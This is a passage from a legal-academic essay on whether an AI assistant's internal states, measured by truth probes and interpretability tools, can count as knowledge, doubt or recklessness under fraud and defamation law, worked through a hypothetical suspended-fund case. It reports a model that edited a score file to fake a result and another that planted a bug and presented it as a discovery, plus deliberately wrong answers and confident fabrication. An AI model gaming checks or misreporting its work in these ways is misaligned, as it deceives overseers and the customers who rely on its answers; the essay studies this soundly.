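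| *Schutte* | Knowledge, which is more than the minimum | A claim on the government, which this is not |
| *Hochfelder* | Knowledge of falsity | Intent to deceive, unless the court accepts extreme recklessness |
| Actual malice | Knowledge of falsity | A defamatory statement about a public official or figure |
| *Model Penal Code*, "knowingly" | Awareness of the suspension, if awareness does not require consciousness | Other elements of the particular offense |
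| *Model Penal Code*, "recklessly" | Disregard of a known risk, with the same proviso | A gross departure from law-abiding conduct |
| *Fraud Act 2006*, section 2 | Knowledge that the reply is untrue | Dishonesty, and intent to gain or to cause loss |

*Derry v Peek* is the easiest of these for the claimant because its language is about belief. The *Model Penal Code* uses the words "aware" and "consciously" disregarding a risk, and *Schutte* refers to being "conscious" of one. A defendant could argue that these words mean conscious experience, which no probe can show. The claimant could answer that the words are meant to separate what a person had in mind from what he merely should have noticed, and that the assistant had the suspension "in mind" in that sense. Courts have never had to choose between these meanings for human defendants, who are conscious when they speak. The claimant's argument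 is reasonable, but a judge would have to extend the words to a new case to accept it, which is harder in criminal law than in a civil claim.

Intent is less certain than knowledge. An assistant that leaves out the withdrawal form only when a fund is suspended seems to be concealing something, but training could have produced this pattern without any aim to mislead customers. A model can also say something it treats as false without trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to answer a question with a single letter even though the user had stated a harmful purpose. It often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was being deliberately unhelpful.

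A flag from the probe also cannot prove that the reply was false. Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, a knowing falsehood can be objectively true, because the definition depends only on what the model believes. Suppose the firm lifted the suspension at noon but left the old notice in its files, and the assistant answered at 12:05. Every reading and intervention result would be the same as in version A. But the customer would have received correct information, so the claim would fail because deceit requires a false statement.

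## Whether a truth signal that never influenced the output is knowledge

In version A, reversing the assistant's internal state changed its answer, so the claimant could argue that the state had guided the reply. Suppose instead that the probe marks the reply as false, but the assistant gives the same reply when investigators reverse the signal. The firm's lawyer will argue that whatever the probe detected did not affect what the assistant told the customer. The claimant's lawyer will answer that fraud depends on what a speaker knew, and that the claimant does not have to prove that the knowledge affected what the speaker said.

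### Four ways a fact can relate to an answer

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the fixed numbers it uses to compute new activations in each conversation. Suppose the firm had trained the assistant on its notices, including the one about the suspension. The suspension could then be a dormant fact, stored in the weights but absent from the activations when the customer asked about withdrawals.

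An idle signal is present in the activations but does not affect the answer. The assistant has processed the notice, and its activations represent the suspension while it replies that the fund is open. It would have given the same reply without that signal, perhaps because it copies a stock phrase from the brochure whenever someone asks about withdrawals.

An overridden signal pushes the model toward the right answer, but a stronger influence outweighs it. The firm may have instructed the assistant to tell every customer that its funds are open, or training may have taught it to repeat that phrase.

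The assistant may also use the signal to construct the falsehood. If it invents a customer who withdrew money yesterday, and does so only when a fund is suspended, information about the suspension has shaped the lie. Version A is another example, because the assistant left out the withdrawal form only when it internally represented the fund as suspended.

Reversing the signal does not show whether it was idle or overridden. In both cases the assistant still replies that the fund is open, since the reversed signal matches the instruction. Investigators also have to remove the instruction. If the assistant then answers that withdrawals are suspended, the instruction was overriding the signal. If it still answers that the fund is open, the signal was probably idle, although a trained habit could produce the same result and is much harder to remove.

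### The salesman's script

Suppose a salesman reads every customer a script stating that the fund allows withdrawals at any time. On Monday he believes it. On Tuesday he reads a notice suspending withdrawals, but he keeps using the same script. His new knowledge hasn't changed what he says, but he is now committing deceit if he intends customers to act on it. Lord Herschell's definition of fraud in *Derry v Peek* does not require that the knowledge affect the wording. The causal link that a claimant in deceit must prove is between the statement and his own loss.

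Requiring that knowledge influence the statement would also excuse some of the worst offenders. Lord Herschell counted it as fraud to make a false statement without caring whether it is true. A speaker who does not care would make the statement either way, so knowing it was false would not influence him. It would be strange if he could escape liability by learning that the statement was false and making it anyway.

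The firm's lawyer has a good reply, which is that we are sure the salesman knows about the suspension because we assume he would use that information in other situations. He would tell his mother not to buy the fund if she called about her savings, and he would name it if his manager asked which funds had suspended withdrawals. His knowledge also gave him a reason to put the script down, and he could have acted on it. The example therefore shows that knowledge need not affect the statement in dispute, but not that a state which could never affect anything he said or did would be knowledge.

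### Files and forgotten facts

The speaker must also have the information when making the statement. The main American authority is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the U.S. Supreme Court introduced the actual malice standard. An elected official who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the New York Times over an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights demonstrators. Some of the advertisement's statements were false, and the newspaper had already published stories that contradicted them. The Alabama Supreme Court inferred malice from the newspaper's irresponsibility in printing the advertisement when its own files would have exposed the errors.

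The U.S. Supreme Court held that the stories in the Times's files did not establish that the newspaper "knew" the advertisement was false, because the plaintiff had to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing it. Those people had not checked the files and had relied on the good reputation of many of the advertisement's sponsors.

The files are more like a dormant fact than an idle signal. Nothing showed that the people who accepted the advertisement had the old stories in mind, whereas the assistant's activations represent the suspension while it replies. The Court was also deciding whose state of mind counted in a large organization. A similar question arises when one component of an AI system has information that another lacks, but that is a separate problem.

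The English case *Low v Bouverie* (1891) avoids that problem because the information was in one man's memory. A prospective lender who wanted a beneficiary's interest in a trust as security asked the trustee whether the beneficiary had already mortgaged it. The trustee mentioned some charges but left out others that he had once had notice of and had forgotten. The Court of Appeal held that he was not liable, because he had answered honestly and, after *Derry v Peek*, carelessness did not amount to deceit. The court also rejected the lender's separate argument that the trustee's letter bound the trustee to its contents.

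An earlier court was less forgiving in *Burrowes v Lock* (1805), where it made another trustee pay even though he said he had not remembered a prior claim when he answered. The judge reasoned that a plaintiff cannot look into a defendant's heart to find out what he remembered. The Court of Appeal in *Low v Bouverie* explained the result on other grounds. The judge's concern was about proof, and investigators can partly address it for a model by replaying the conversation and checking whether the model's activations represented the fact.

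Research on hidden knowledge provides the closest parallel in a model to the trustee's memory. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues compare two ways of ranking candidate answers to a factual question. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answers as text, and the other uses a classifier trained on the model's activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the classifier ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than the probabilities do. They found hidden knowledge in the models they tested. In some cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in repeated attempts.

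The classifier can rank an answer only after somebody supplies it, much as people who cannot recall a name often recognize it on a list. The trustee in *Low v Bouverie* would presumably have recognized the missing mortgages if the lender had named them, but he still was not a liar. On that reasoning, hidden knowledge of this kind would not make a model's false answer deceit unless the fact was also active when the model answered.

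### Information that reasoning cannot reach

Activity alone cannot be enough either, because a mind can use information that the person does not believe in any ordinary sense. The philosopher Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. On some theories of language, anyone who understands English has internal states that represent its rules of grammar, though most speakers cannot state those rules or reason with them. Suppose a man believes that if a certain rule exists, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. Suppose also that the man's brain uses that rule whenever he hears a sentence. He still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because his reasoning has no access to the rule.

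The rule influences how the man understands every sentence, but he does not believe it. So a claimant cannot prove that a signal was a belief just by proving that it affected the assistant's output. Stich distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states in two ways: people are normally aware of their beliefs when the occasion arises, and they can combine one belief with almost any other to draw a conclusion. The second can be tested in a model without deciding whether the model is conscious.

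Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion is ambiguous. It could require that the truth signal influence the particular output in question, or that it influence the model's outputs in general. The salesman's belief meets the criterion only on the second reading, so that reading is better for legal purposes.

The law should then treat a signal that the model did not use for this output differently from one that it never uses. The sound of a kettle carries information about how hot the water is but does not switch the kettle off. Activations may contain many similar by-products, which a classifier could decode even though no later part of the model responds to them. Treating such a by-product as knowledge would make a firm's liability depend on how sophisticated its opponent's classifier was.

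Nobody can prove that a state has no use anywhere, because the assistant could be asked endless questions. It is fairer to ask the claimant to show that the state has some use. A single use is weak evidence, since the grammar rules also have one. The case is stronger if the same state affects several unrelated tasks, such as listing restrictions, comparing two funds and deciding whether to process a withdrawal.

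### What a model can put into words

Until 2026 there was little evidence about which internal states a large commercial model can use in this flexible way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the question in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the pattern in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. To build it, they measured how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over many positions in a thousand texts:

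J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here *h* is the list of activations at the chosen layer and *h_final* is the list at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The reading for any moment is then

softmax(W · norm(J·h))

where *W* is the model's own table for converting its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, *norm* rescales the numbers, and *softmax* turns the scores into values that add up to 1. The words with the highest values are the ones the model is, on average, in a position to say. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model could talk about if the occasion arose, rather than what it happens to be saying in one text.

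A list of words could still be a passive record. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, compares such a record to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong one for "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

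Another experiment is the best evidence so far that idle signals exist. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and replaced the pattern for that language with the pattern for another. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The word for the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the answers in the last two did not depend on it.

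The firm's lawyer can cite this as a reminder that a reading alone does not show influence, while the claimant's lawyer can reply that a state with no effect on one task can control the answer to another. Both also face a complication, because the model was plainly using the fact that the passage was Spanish when it continued in Spanish, but through some other representation of that fact. If investigators reverse one signal and the answer stays the same, they have shown that the answer did not depend on that signal, but the information may have reached the answer by another route.

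A test with line lengths shows that asking a model a question can change what is accessible to it. The model continued passages whose lines were roughly equal in length, and it started each new line at about the right place. It was evidently tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count looked like one of Stich's subdoxastic states while the model was only continuing the text, but the question made it accessible. An investigator who asks the assistant about restrictions after the event might therefore create the accessible state she is looking for.

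The patterns that the lens finds, which the researchers call the J-space, make up a small part of the model's activity. Typically about 25 are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. This matters for anyone relying on a probe, because most of the probe may lie outside the J-space. In an experiment with 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the researchers built probes for the intermediate concept by subtracting one average from another, much as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. Only 10 to 15 percent of a typical probe lay in the J-space, but swapping that part for the matching part of another concept's probe changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also kept the change from re-entering the J-space.

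So a probe can be accurate mainly because it reads material that the model uses little in its reasoning. An expert witness should test which part of a truth probe's reading has effects. However, the lens cannot replace the truth probe. It lists separate words without showing how they fit together, so "suspended" might appear whether the assistant represented the fund as suspended or was only considering a rumor that it was. Some concepts also have no single word, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of the lens's readings.

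The research may help interpret the words "aware" and "consciously" in the *Model Penal Code*. Philosophers use the term *access consciousness* for information that is ready for use in reasoning, speech and action, with or without any experience of it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, but a claimant could argue that awareness in criminal law means this kind of access. This proposal is more definite than saying the assistant had the suspension "in mind", and investigators could test it.

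### Overridden answers and fabricated ones

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 report on the model's testing, describes a trained habit overriding a correct calculation. During training, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reached −½S = −12, multiplied both sides by −2, and correctly obtained S = 24, but then gave the answer as 48. It repeatedly identified the mistake, corrected it, and wrote 48 again. At one point it wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, and its final boxed answer was still 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

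The training data contained the wrong answer to this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for 48. When the researchers traced the causes of the answer inside the model, they found a feature, an internal pattern with an identifiable role, that promoted saying "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the same behavior in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model usually recovered but occasionally returned an empty answer.

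This is good evidence that a model can compute one answer and give another. The correct answer was in the written reasoning, so no probe was needed to find it. Anthropic saw the behavior in training and did not observe such distressed episodes in ordinary pilot use. It is also uncertain whether 24 was the only answer the model believed. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced the explanation that "the standard answer is 48", so the model may have remembered one answer and calculated another.

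If a clerk behaved like this, a court would probably find that he knew the right figure and had no wish to deceive anyone. A slip of the tongue is not fraud even when the speaker knows the truth, because he does not mean to make the statement. But a clerk who tells customers that the fund is open because his manager ordered him to knows that the statement is false and means to make it. An assistant that follows the firm's instruction despite a correct internal signal is more like the second clerk than the first. The person who wrote the instruction is an obvious defendant as well.

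Gurnee and colleagues asked a model questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and wrote the opening of its reply so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, far more than when they made the model choose its preferred option. In 88 percent of cases, the model still argued for the option they had chosen. When they made it begin with a factual error, or with a preference that plainly did not fit the person described, it argued for that opening only 3 percent of the time. The questions with no agreed answer tested preferences rather than beliefs about facts, and the researchers did not test whether the pattern for "BUT" affected anything that followed. Still, the contrast suggests that models usually act on a signal that a factual statement is wrong, which makes cases where they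 fail to do so more significant.

A model also appears to use such signals at times to construct a falsehood. In a test before its release, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another test, it failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one, and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" before the model had written any word connected with deception. These words fit a plan to make invented data look plausible, but the researchers report no interventions on the patterns in these cases, so nobody has shown that the model would have acted differently without them.

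### The fund example, version B

In version B, the assistant processes the notice and tells the customer that the fund allows withdrawals at any time. Just before the assistant makes this claim, a well-tested probe scores it 0.06, well on the false side. Investigators replay the conversation 200 times with the state intact, 200 times with it reversed, and 200 times with equally large changes in random directions. They then repeat all 600 replays with an added customer request to "list the fund's restrictions". These figures are invented.

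| What the investigators count | State intact | State reversed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that the fund is open | 196 of 200 | 197 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
| Lists that mention the suspension | 184 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 181 of 200 |

Reversing the state made a difference of half a percentage point to the original answer, well within the margin of error of about 2.6 points for 200 runs on each side. The investigators cannot exclude a small effect, but the reply clearly did not depend on the state as it did in version A. The effect on the list of restrictions was 86 points.

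The investigators still have to show that the state existed when the assistant answered, and did not arise only when the customer asked for the list. They can test this because a language model of this type processes text from left to right, and its activations for earlier words stay the same when more words follow. Investigators can reverse the state in the notice and the first reply, without intervening from the second request onward. If the list still changes, it depended on a state that was already there when the customer received the false answer. Gurnee and colleagues saw this kind of effect. They added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, and the word appeared only later, when the model reported what thought it had detected.

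To find out whether the signal for "suspended" was idle or overridden, investigators could remove the firm's instructions and ask again. If the assistant still replies that the fund is open, they can strengthen the signal to see whether the answer changes. In 192 swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, doubling the strength raised the number that succeeded from 76 to 101. But strengthening the signal a lot shows what the assistant could have been made to say, and is weaker evidence about what happened in an unaltered conversation.

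If these tests indicate that the signal did not influence the output, the assistant resembles either the salesman, who hears himself tell customers something he knows to be false, or a clerk who read the notice this morning but has answered "yes, at any time" a thousand times and says it again without thinking. The clerk too would mention the suspension if asked to list the restrictions. But like William Derry, he failed to think of something he knew, and he has probably not committed deceit.

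The absent-minded clerk and the salesman could both have used what they knew, so availability does not distinguish them. But only the salesman recognizes that what he is saying is false. For the assistant, the nearest equivalent to that recognition is a probe reading on the reply itself. If the probe shows only that the assistant represented the notice accurately, the assistant is more like the clerk. In version B, the probe marked the claim that the fund was open as false, which suggests the assistant is more like the salesman.

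Timing matters for the same reason. Researchers often take a probe's reading at the full stop that ends a statement, after the model has produced every word of it. A signal that appears only there could not have influenced the statement. In that case the model resembles a speaker who realizes his mistake just after making it. He may have a duty to correct himself, but he did not know the statement was false when he made it. Version B avoids this difficulty because the low score came before the statement.

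### Where the three views differ

| Case | Only people and companies can know | Knowledge follows from capacity | A belief state can be knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant fact | No | Yes, if the assistant can readily retrieve and use it | No |
| Signal with no use that anyone can find | No | No | No |
| Idle signal with other uses, as in version B | No | Yes | Yes, if it was active in time and marked the reply as false |
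| Overridden signal | No | Yes | Yes, unless the instruction or habit changed the belief itself |
| Signal used to construct the falsehood | No | Yes | Yes |

Those who think that only people and companies can know things would consider this question irrelevant. *Sullivan* supports them, because the Court looked for the state of mind of particular people at the newspaper. They would ask whether anyone at the firm had seen the readings. An overridden signal might still interest them, because it could lead to the employee who wrote the instruction that overrode it.

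The capacity view gives the claimant the easiest win in version B. All four of Chopra and White's conditions hold, because the list of restrictions proves that the assistant can use the notice. But they also hold for the absent-minded clerk, and for the trustee in *Low v Bouverie* if he would have remembered the mortgages after a moment's thought. As in William Derry's case, the view does not distinguish between having a fact available and having it in mind.

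People who hold the third view can read the use criterion strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, the state in version B was not functioning as a belief when the assistant replied, because it was not guiding the reply. That awkwardly implies that the salesman stops believing in the suspension whenever he picks up his script. The looser reading avoids this and still excludes by-products that affect nothing. It is the better reading, but a court that adopted it would be relying on experiments that researchers have so far run only on the names of languages and countries, not on the truth of what a model tells a customer.

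Even on the looser reading, the signal's lack of influence would make it harder for the claimant to prove intent. The assistant in version B would have given the same reply about a fund that was open, so the reply is poor evidence that any part of the system was directed at keeping money in a suspended one. In a claim for deceit, the firm's decision to offer the assistant as a source of information might establish that someone meant the customer to act on the answer, but a securities claim under *Hochfelder* would be much harder to prove.

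## Doubt, missing belief and recklessness

In versions A and B, the assistant had processed the suspension notice, and the dispute was over what it did with the information. But most false statements by language models occur because the model lacks good information either way and produces something plausible, so it has no settled belief that the statement is false. A claimant who can't prove knowledge may still be able to prove recklessness, which covers speakers who doubt what they say or have no belief about it. This raises the questions of how much doubt the law requires and which of a model's internal states could count as doubt.

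### How much doubt is enough

In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), St. Amant was a candidate for public office in Louisiana. In a televised speech in 1962, he read out a union member's answers to questions, which falsely suggested that a deputy sheriff had taken money from the president of a Teamsters local. St. Amant had no personal knowledge about the deputy and had not checked the story with people in the union office. Louisiana's highest court thought this was reckless, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed because nothing showed that St. Amant was aware the story was probably false. He had known the union member for eight months, had verified other things he said, and thought he was putting himself in danger by speaking out.

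The opinion describes the required state of mind in two ways, as "serious doubts" about the truth and, in words the Court took from an earlier case, as a "high degree of awareness" of probable falsity. These are not quite the same, because someone who sees a 40 percent chance that a story is wrong might well have serious doubts without thinking it is probably false. Human witnesses rarely put percentages on their doubts, so a court can usually treat the two phrases as one test. The difference could matter for a model, because the evidence of its doubt might be a number.

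The Court acknowledged the objection that its test "puts a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who never inquires may never come to doubt. It accepted this drawback to keep people from censoring themselves when they discuss public officials. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check and did not. The majority's reason hardly applies to an investment firm's answers about its funds, but under *Derry v Peek* a failure to check is not fraud either.

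In *Schutte*, the pharmacies argued that the phrase "usual and customary" was so unclear that they could at most have guessed its meaning. The U.S. Supreme Court answered with the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". He can learn little from the sign alone. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the cars around him are all doing 48, he is aware of a high risk that 80 is too fast, even if he isn't certain. So uncertainty is no defense for someone who is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead.

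A footnote left open whether a defendant could also be reckless because the risk was so obvious that he should have known of it, even if he did not. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, the law is unclear because this question remains unanswered. Securities cases come closer to accepting this kind of recklessness. Their standard is an extreme departure from ordinary care. A claimant without access to the model's activations would prefer this standard, because a clerk who answers questions about people's savings without looking anything up has departed far from ordinary care, whatever he was thinking.

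### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who bluff in exams. They asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of their explanation is statistical. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. If 20 percent of birthdays in the text appear only once, they would expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. A fund's status on a particular afternoon is just as arbitrary, and a recent suspension may not be in the training text at all.

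The rest of the explanation concerns grading. Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing pays however small *p* is. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

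p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent confident would expect 0.6 points under ordinary grading and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the new rule, so it should abstain. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

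*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know. Training on these preferences tends to produce models that sound sure whether or not anything inside them supports their answers.

This account makes recklessness a natural charge, but it describes incentives and does not show that doubt accompanied any particular false answer. The same paper reports that models systematically overestimate their chances of being correct. If training raises a model's internal confidence as well as making its answers sound more confident, the model resembles the clerk with last year's brochure, who is sure of his wrong answer, more than a bluffing student.

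### Confidence and familiarity inside a model

The evidence on whether models register their own uncertainty is mixed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, write that models, unlike human speakers, have no internal conception of expertise or confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) takes the opposite view in its review of why models make things up, citing 2022 experiments by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. Those experiments found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and able to evaluate their own answers. Such questions are quite different from a customer's question about a fund, but the results make it hard to flatly deny that models have internal confidence, even if that confidence is often too high.

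An internal reading of 60 percent is useful only if the measure is calibrated. Investigators could start from the probability the model assigns to its answer, though that probability is split among the many ways the model can phrase the same answer. This kind of probability did about as well as a probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured how well each method ranked answers, and a method can rank answers well without being calibrated.

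Asking the question repeatedly is easier and can expose a guess, as the three birthdays show. It works less well on yes-or-no questions. A model that is 60 percent confident that a fund is open may answer "open" every time, because that is always its best guess. In such cases, an investigator would need an internal measure of the model's confidence.

A related signal is whether the model recognizes what the question is about. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers found that the internal features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When someone asks about a famous person, such as Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppress them and the model answers. When the researchers asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, the model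 said it didn't know who he was. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, it claimed that Batkin played chess.

So the signal helps determine whether the model answers at all. It can also fail, as it did when the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named a famous one that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model did not have the fact it needed. This evidence comes from traces of a few prompts in one model, but it suggests that made-up answers that look alike can have different causes. If the model answers while the signal for an unfamiliar name is active, a claimant can call that signal doubt. If a familiar name has switched the signal off, the made-up answer is closer to an honest mistake, unless some other measure shows low confidence.

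This weakens Judge Adams's inference from fabrication to malice in *Starbuck*. In *St. Amant*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise said that a publisher's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade if the story is "the product of his imagination". But a model can invent a story while no signal of unfamiliarity is active, so the invention alone proves little about the model's internal state.

Low confidence bears on section 526(b) of the Restatement, which concerns the confidence a speaker conveys, while a signal of unfamiliarity bears more on section 526(c), which concerns the basis he claims. A speaker can be confident about something unfamiliar. For example, a clerk who has never heard of a fund may be fairly sure that it allows withdrawals, because nearly all funds do, while knowing that he has no information about this one.

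### The fund example, version C

In version C, nobody has given the assistant the suspension notice. It is internally 60 percent confident that the fund allows withdrawals at any time, and it tells the customer so without reservation.

Section 526(b) requires comparing the assistant's confidence with the confidence its reply conveyed. Investigators can try to measure the first, but the second is a matter of interpretation. A customer who asks the firm's own assistant about one of its funds and gets an unqualified yes would probably take the answer as close to certain. If that means 95 percent, the assistant's actual confidence was 35 points lower than its reply conveyed. It is no defense that the assistant's internal state favored the answer, because the misrepresentation lies in how sure it sounded. "Probably, but I can't confirm it" would have been just as consistent with that internal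 state without misleading the customer about it.

The firm could point to a notice under the chat window. Wachter and colleagues collected such notices, including one in which Google told users that Gemini may display inaccurate information, "so double-check its responses". The firm would argue that, after such a warning, an unqualified answer implies only that the assistant is making its best guess. This argument has some force for a general chatbot, but less for an assistant that a firm provides to answer questions about its own products. The customer also can't tell from a warning beside every answer which ones are guesses. Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds could provide evidence of what an answer implies. If the firm had instructed the assistant to answer only when it was more than 90 percent confident, the firm could hardly argue that an unqualified answer was meant to convey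 less confidence than that.

The other tests don't depend on this gap, and they are harder to apply at 60 percent. Under *Derry v Peek*, the firm would say that thinking something more likely than not is a belief, if a weak one. The claimant would say that a clerk who thinks "probably" doesn't yet believe the fund is open. Ordinary usage supports the claimant, but Lord Herschell did not have to decide how much confidence belief requires. For actual malice, the two phrases in *St. Amant* lead to different results at 60 percent. *Schutte* is easier to apply, because a 40 percent risk of misinforming someone about access to their savings is substantial and hard to justify when the assistant could have added a few words of caution.

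The next table repeats the exercise at other levels of confidence, assuming that the internal reading counts as the speaker's own confidence and that a court would treat it as conscious in the sense the tests require. The actual malice row uses a hypothetical, equally confident false statement about a public official.

| Test | 95 percent confident | 60 percent (version C) | 10 percent confident |
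|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement section 526(b) | Not met, unless the reply conveyed complete certainty | Met, if a flat answer implies near certainty | Met; section 526(a), on belief in falsity, probably is too |
| *Derry v Peek* | Honest belief | Disputed | No honest belief |
| Actual malice | No serious doubts | Serious doubts perhaps, but not probable falsity | Met |
| *Schutte* | Risk probably too small | Probably met | Met |
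| US securities fraud, if recklessness suffices | Probably not met | Depends on how far a guess departs from ordinary care | Met |
| *Fraud Act 2006*, section 2, knowledge only | Arguably met | Met | Met |

The *Fraud Act* row looks odd because a speaker who is 95 percent sure of a statement may still know that it "might be" untrue. If that knowledge were enough for the offense, most confident people would eventually commit it, so the requirement of dishonesty has to be the main limit.

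At 95 percent, the assistant has a good defense on confidence, but the source of that confidence also matters. If the assistant had a current fact sheet that omitted the suspension, its confidence was well founded. If it had only the general fact that most funds are open, a claimant could argue under section 526(c) that the reply implied it had information about this fund. She would still have to show that the assistant "knew" it had no such information, and her best evidence would be a signal of unfamiliarity.

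At 10 percent confidence, a yes-or-no question is nearly a case of knowledge, because an assistant that is 10 percent confident that the fund is open is 90 percent confident that it isn't. On an open-ended question, such as someone's birthday, a model might give no date more than a 10 percent chance. If it states the likeliest one, its answer is probably false by its own estimate, but it doesn't represent any other date as true. Section 526(b) fits that case more naturally than any rule about lying, because it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything contrary to the statement.

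Under section 526(b), a claimant must still prove that the statement was false, that somebody intended the customer to rely on it, and that the customer did. These requirements limit the section's reach, which might otherwise be too broad because models sound sure of nearly everything. Where they are met, a large gap between a model's internal and expressed confidence seems a fair ground for complaint. Developers could reduce that gap by training models to express doubt when their internal confidence is low.

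### "Without belief in its truth"

The critics' argument that a model can't lie because it has no beliefs seems to make fraud much easier for claimants to prove. A model with no beliefs makes every statement "without belief in its truth", so every false statement it makes satisfies that part of Lord Herschell's definition of fraud. The customer in the fund example would not need a truth probe or an expert witness, because she could cite *AI Narrative Breakdown* for the claim that models have no beliefs.

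The argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a stopped clock, which has no beliefs but does not defraud the people who rely on it. It would also make it irrelevant whether the assistant had excellent information or none. If intention and reliance were proved, a firm would be liable in deceit for any falsehood its software produced, however careful the firm had been, although *Derry v Peek* protects even careless speakers if they are honest.

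One reply is that the phrase describes a speaker who could have had a belief and didn't, much as we don't call a stone blind because it could never have seen. The Restatement supports a more precise version, in which a missing belief is culpable only when the speaker is aware that it is missing. Under a comment that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Schutte*, it is enough for fraud that a speaker, "being conscious that he has neither knowledge nor belief", asserts something as fact. The clerk who says whatever will end the call meets this description because he is aware that he has no idea, but a stopped clock doesn't, because it isn't aware of anything.

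This resolves the puzzle for anyone who thinks models have no mental states, because a model without mental states can't be conscious of lacking a belief. A claim is still possible on the view that a belief state inside a model can count as knowledge. The model would need some states that work as beliefs, none that supports this statement, and a signal that registers the lack, such as the one that made Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to say who Michael Batkin was. If that signal was active and the model answered anyway, the phrase "without belief in its truth" would fit the model much as it fits the clerk. If no such signal was active, the claimant would be relying on a bare absence of belief, and her argument would fail because a stopped clock lacks belief too.

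The firm's lawyer has to be careful about arguing that models have no beliefs. If the assistant isn't a speaker, the claimant will say that the firm is, and that nobody at the firm had any belief about this reply. The same puzzle then applies to the firm. The natural answer is that the staff honestly believed the assistant's answers were accurate in general, and that this belief covers the individual answers, much as an editor can trust a reporter without checking every line. That answer depends on what the staff actually believed. If they expected a certain share of the answers to be wrong, the issue becomes whether the firm itself was reckless in deploying the assistant.

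### Indifference to truth and careless speech

A milder argument is that models have no concern for truth. Wachter and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a speaker wants to influence his audience and is more or less indifferent to whether what he says is true. They call models "incidental truth tellers" because their true answers result from probability and human feedback rather than an intention to tell the truth. This sounds much like Lord Herschell's speaker, who makes a statement "careless whether it be true or false".

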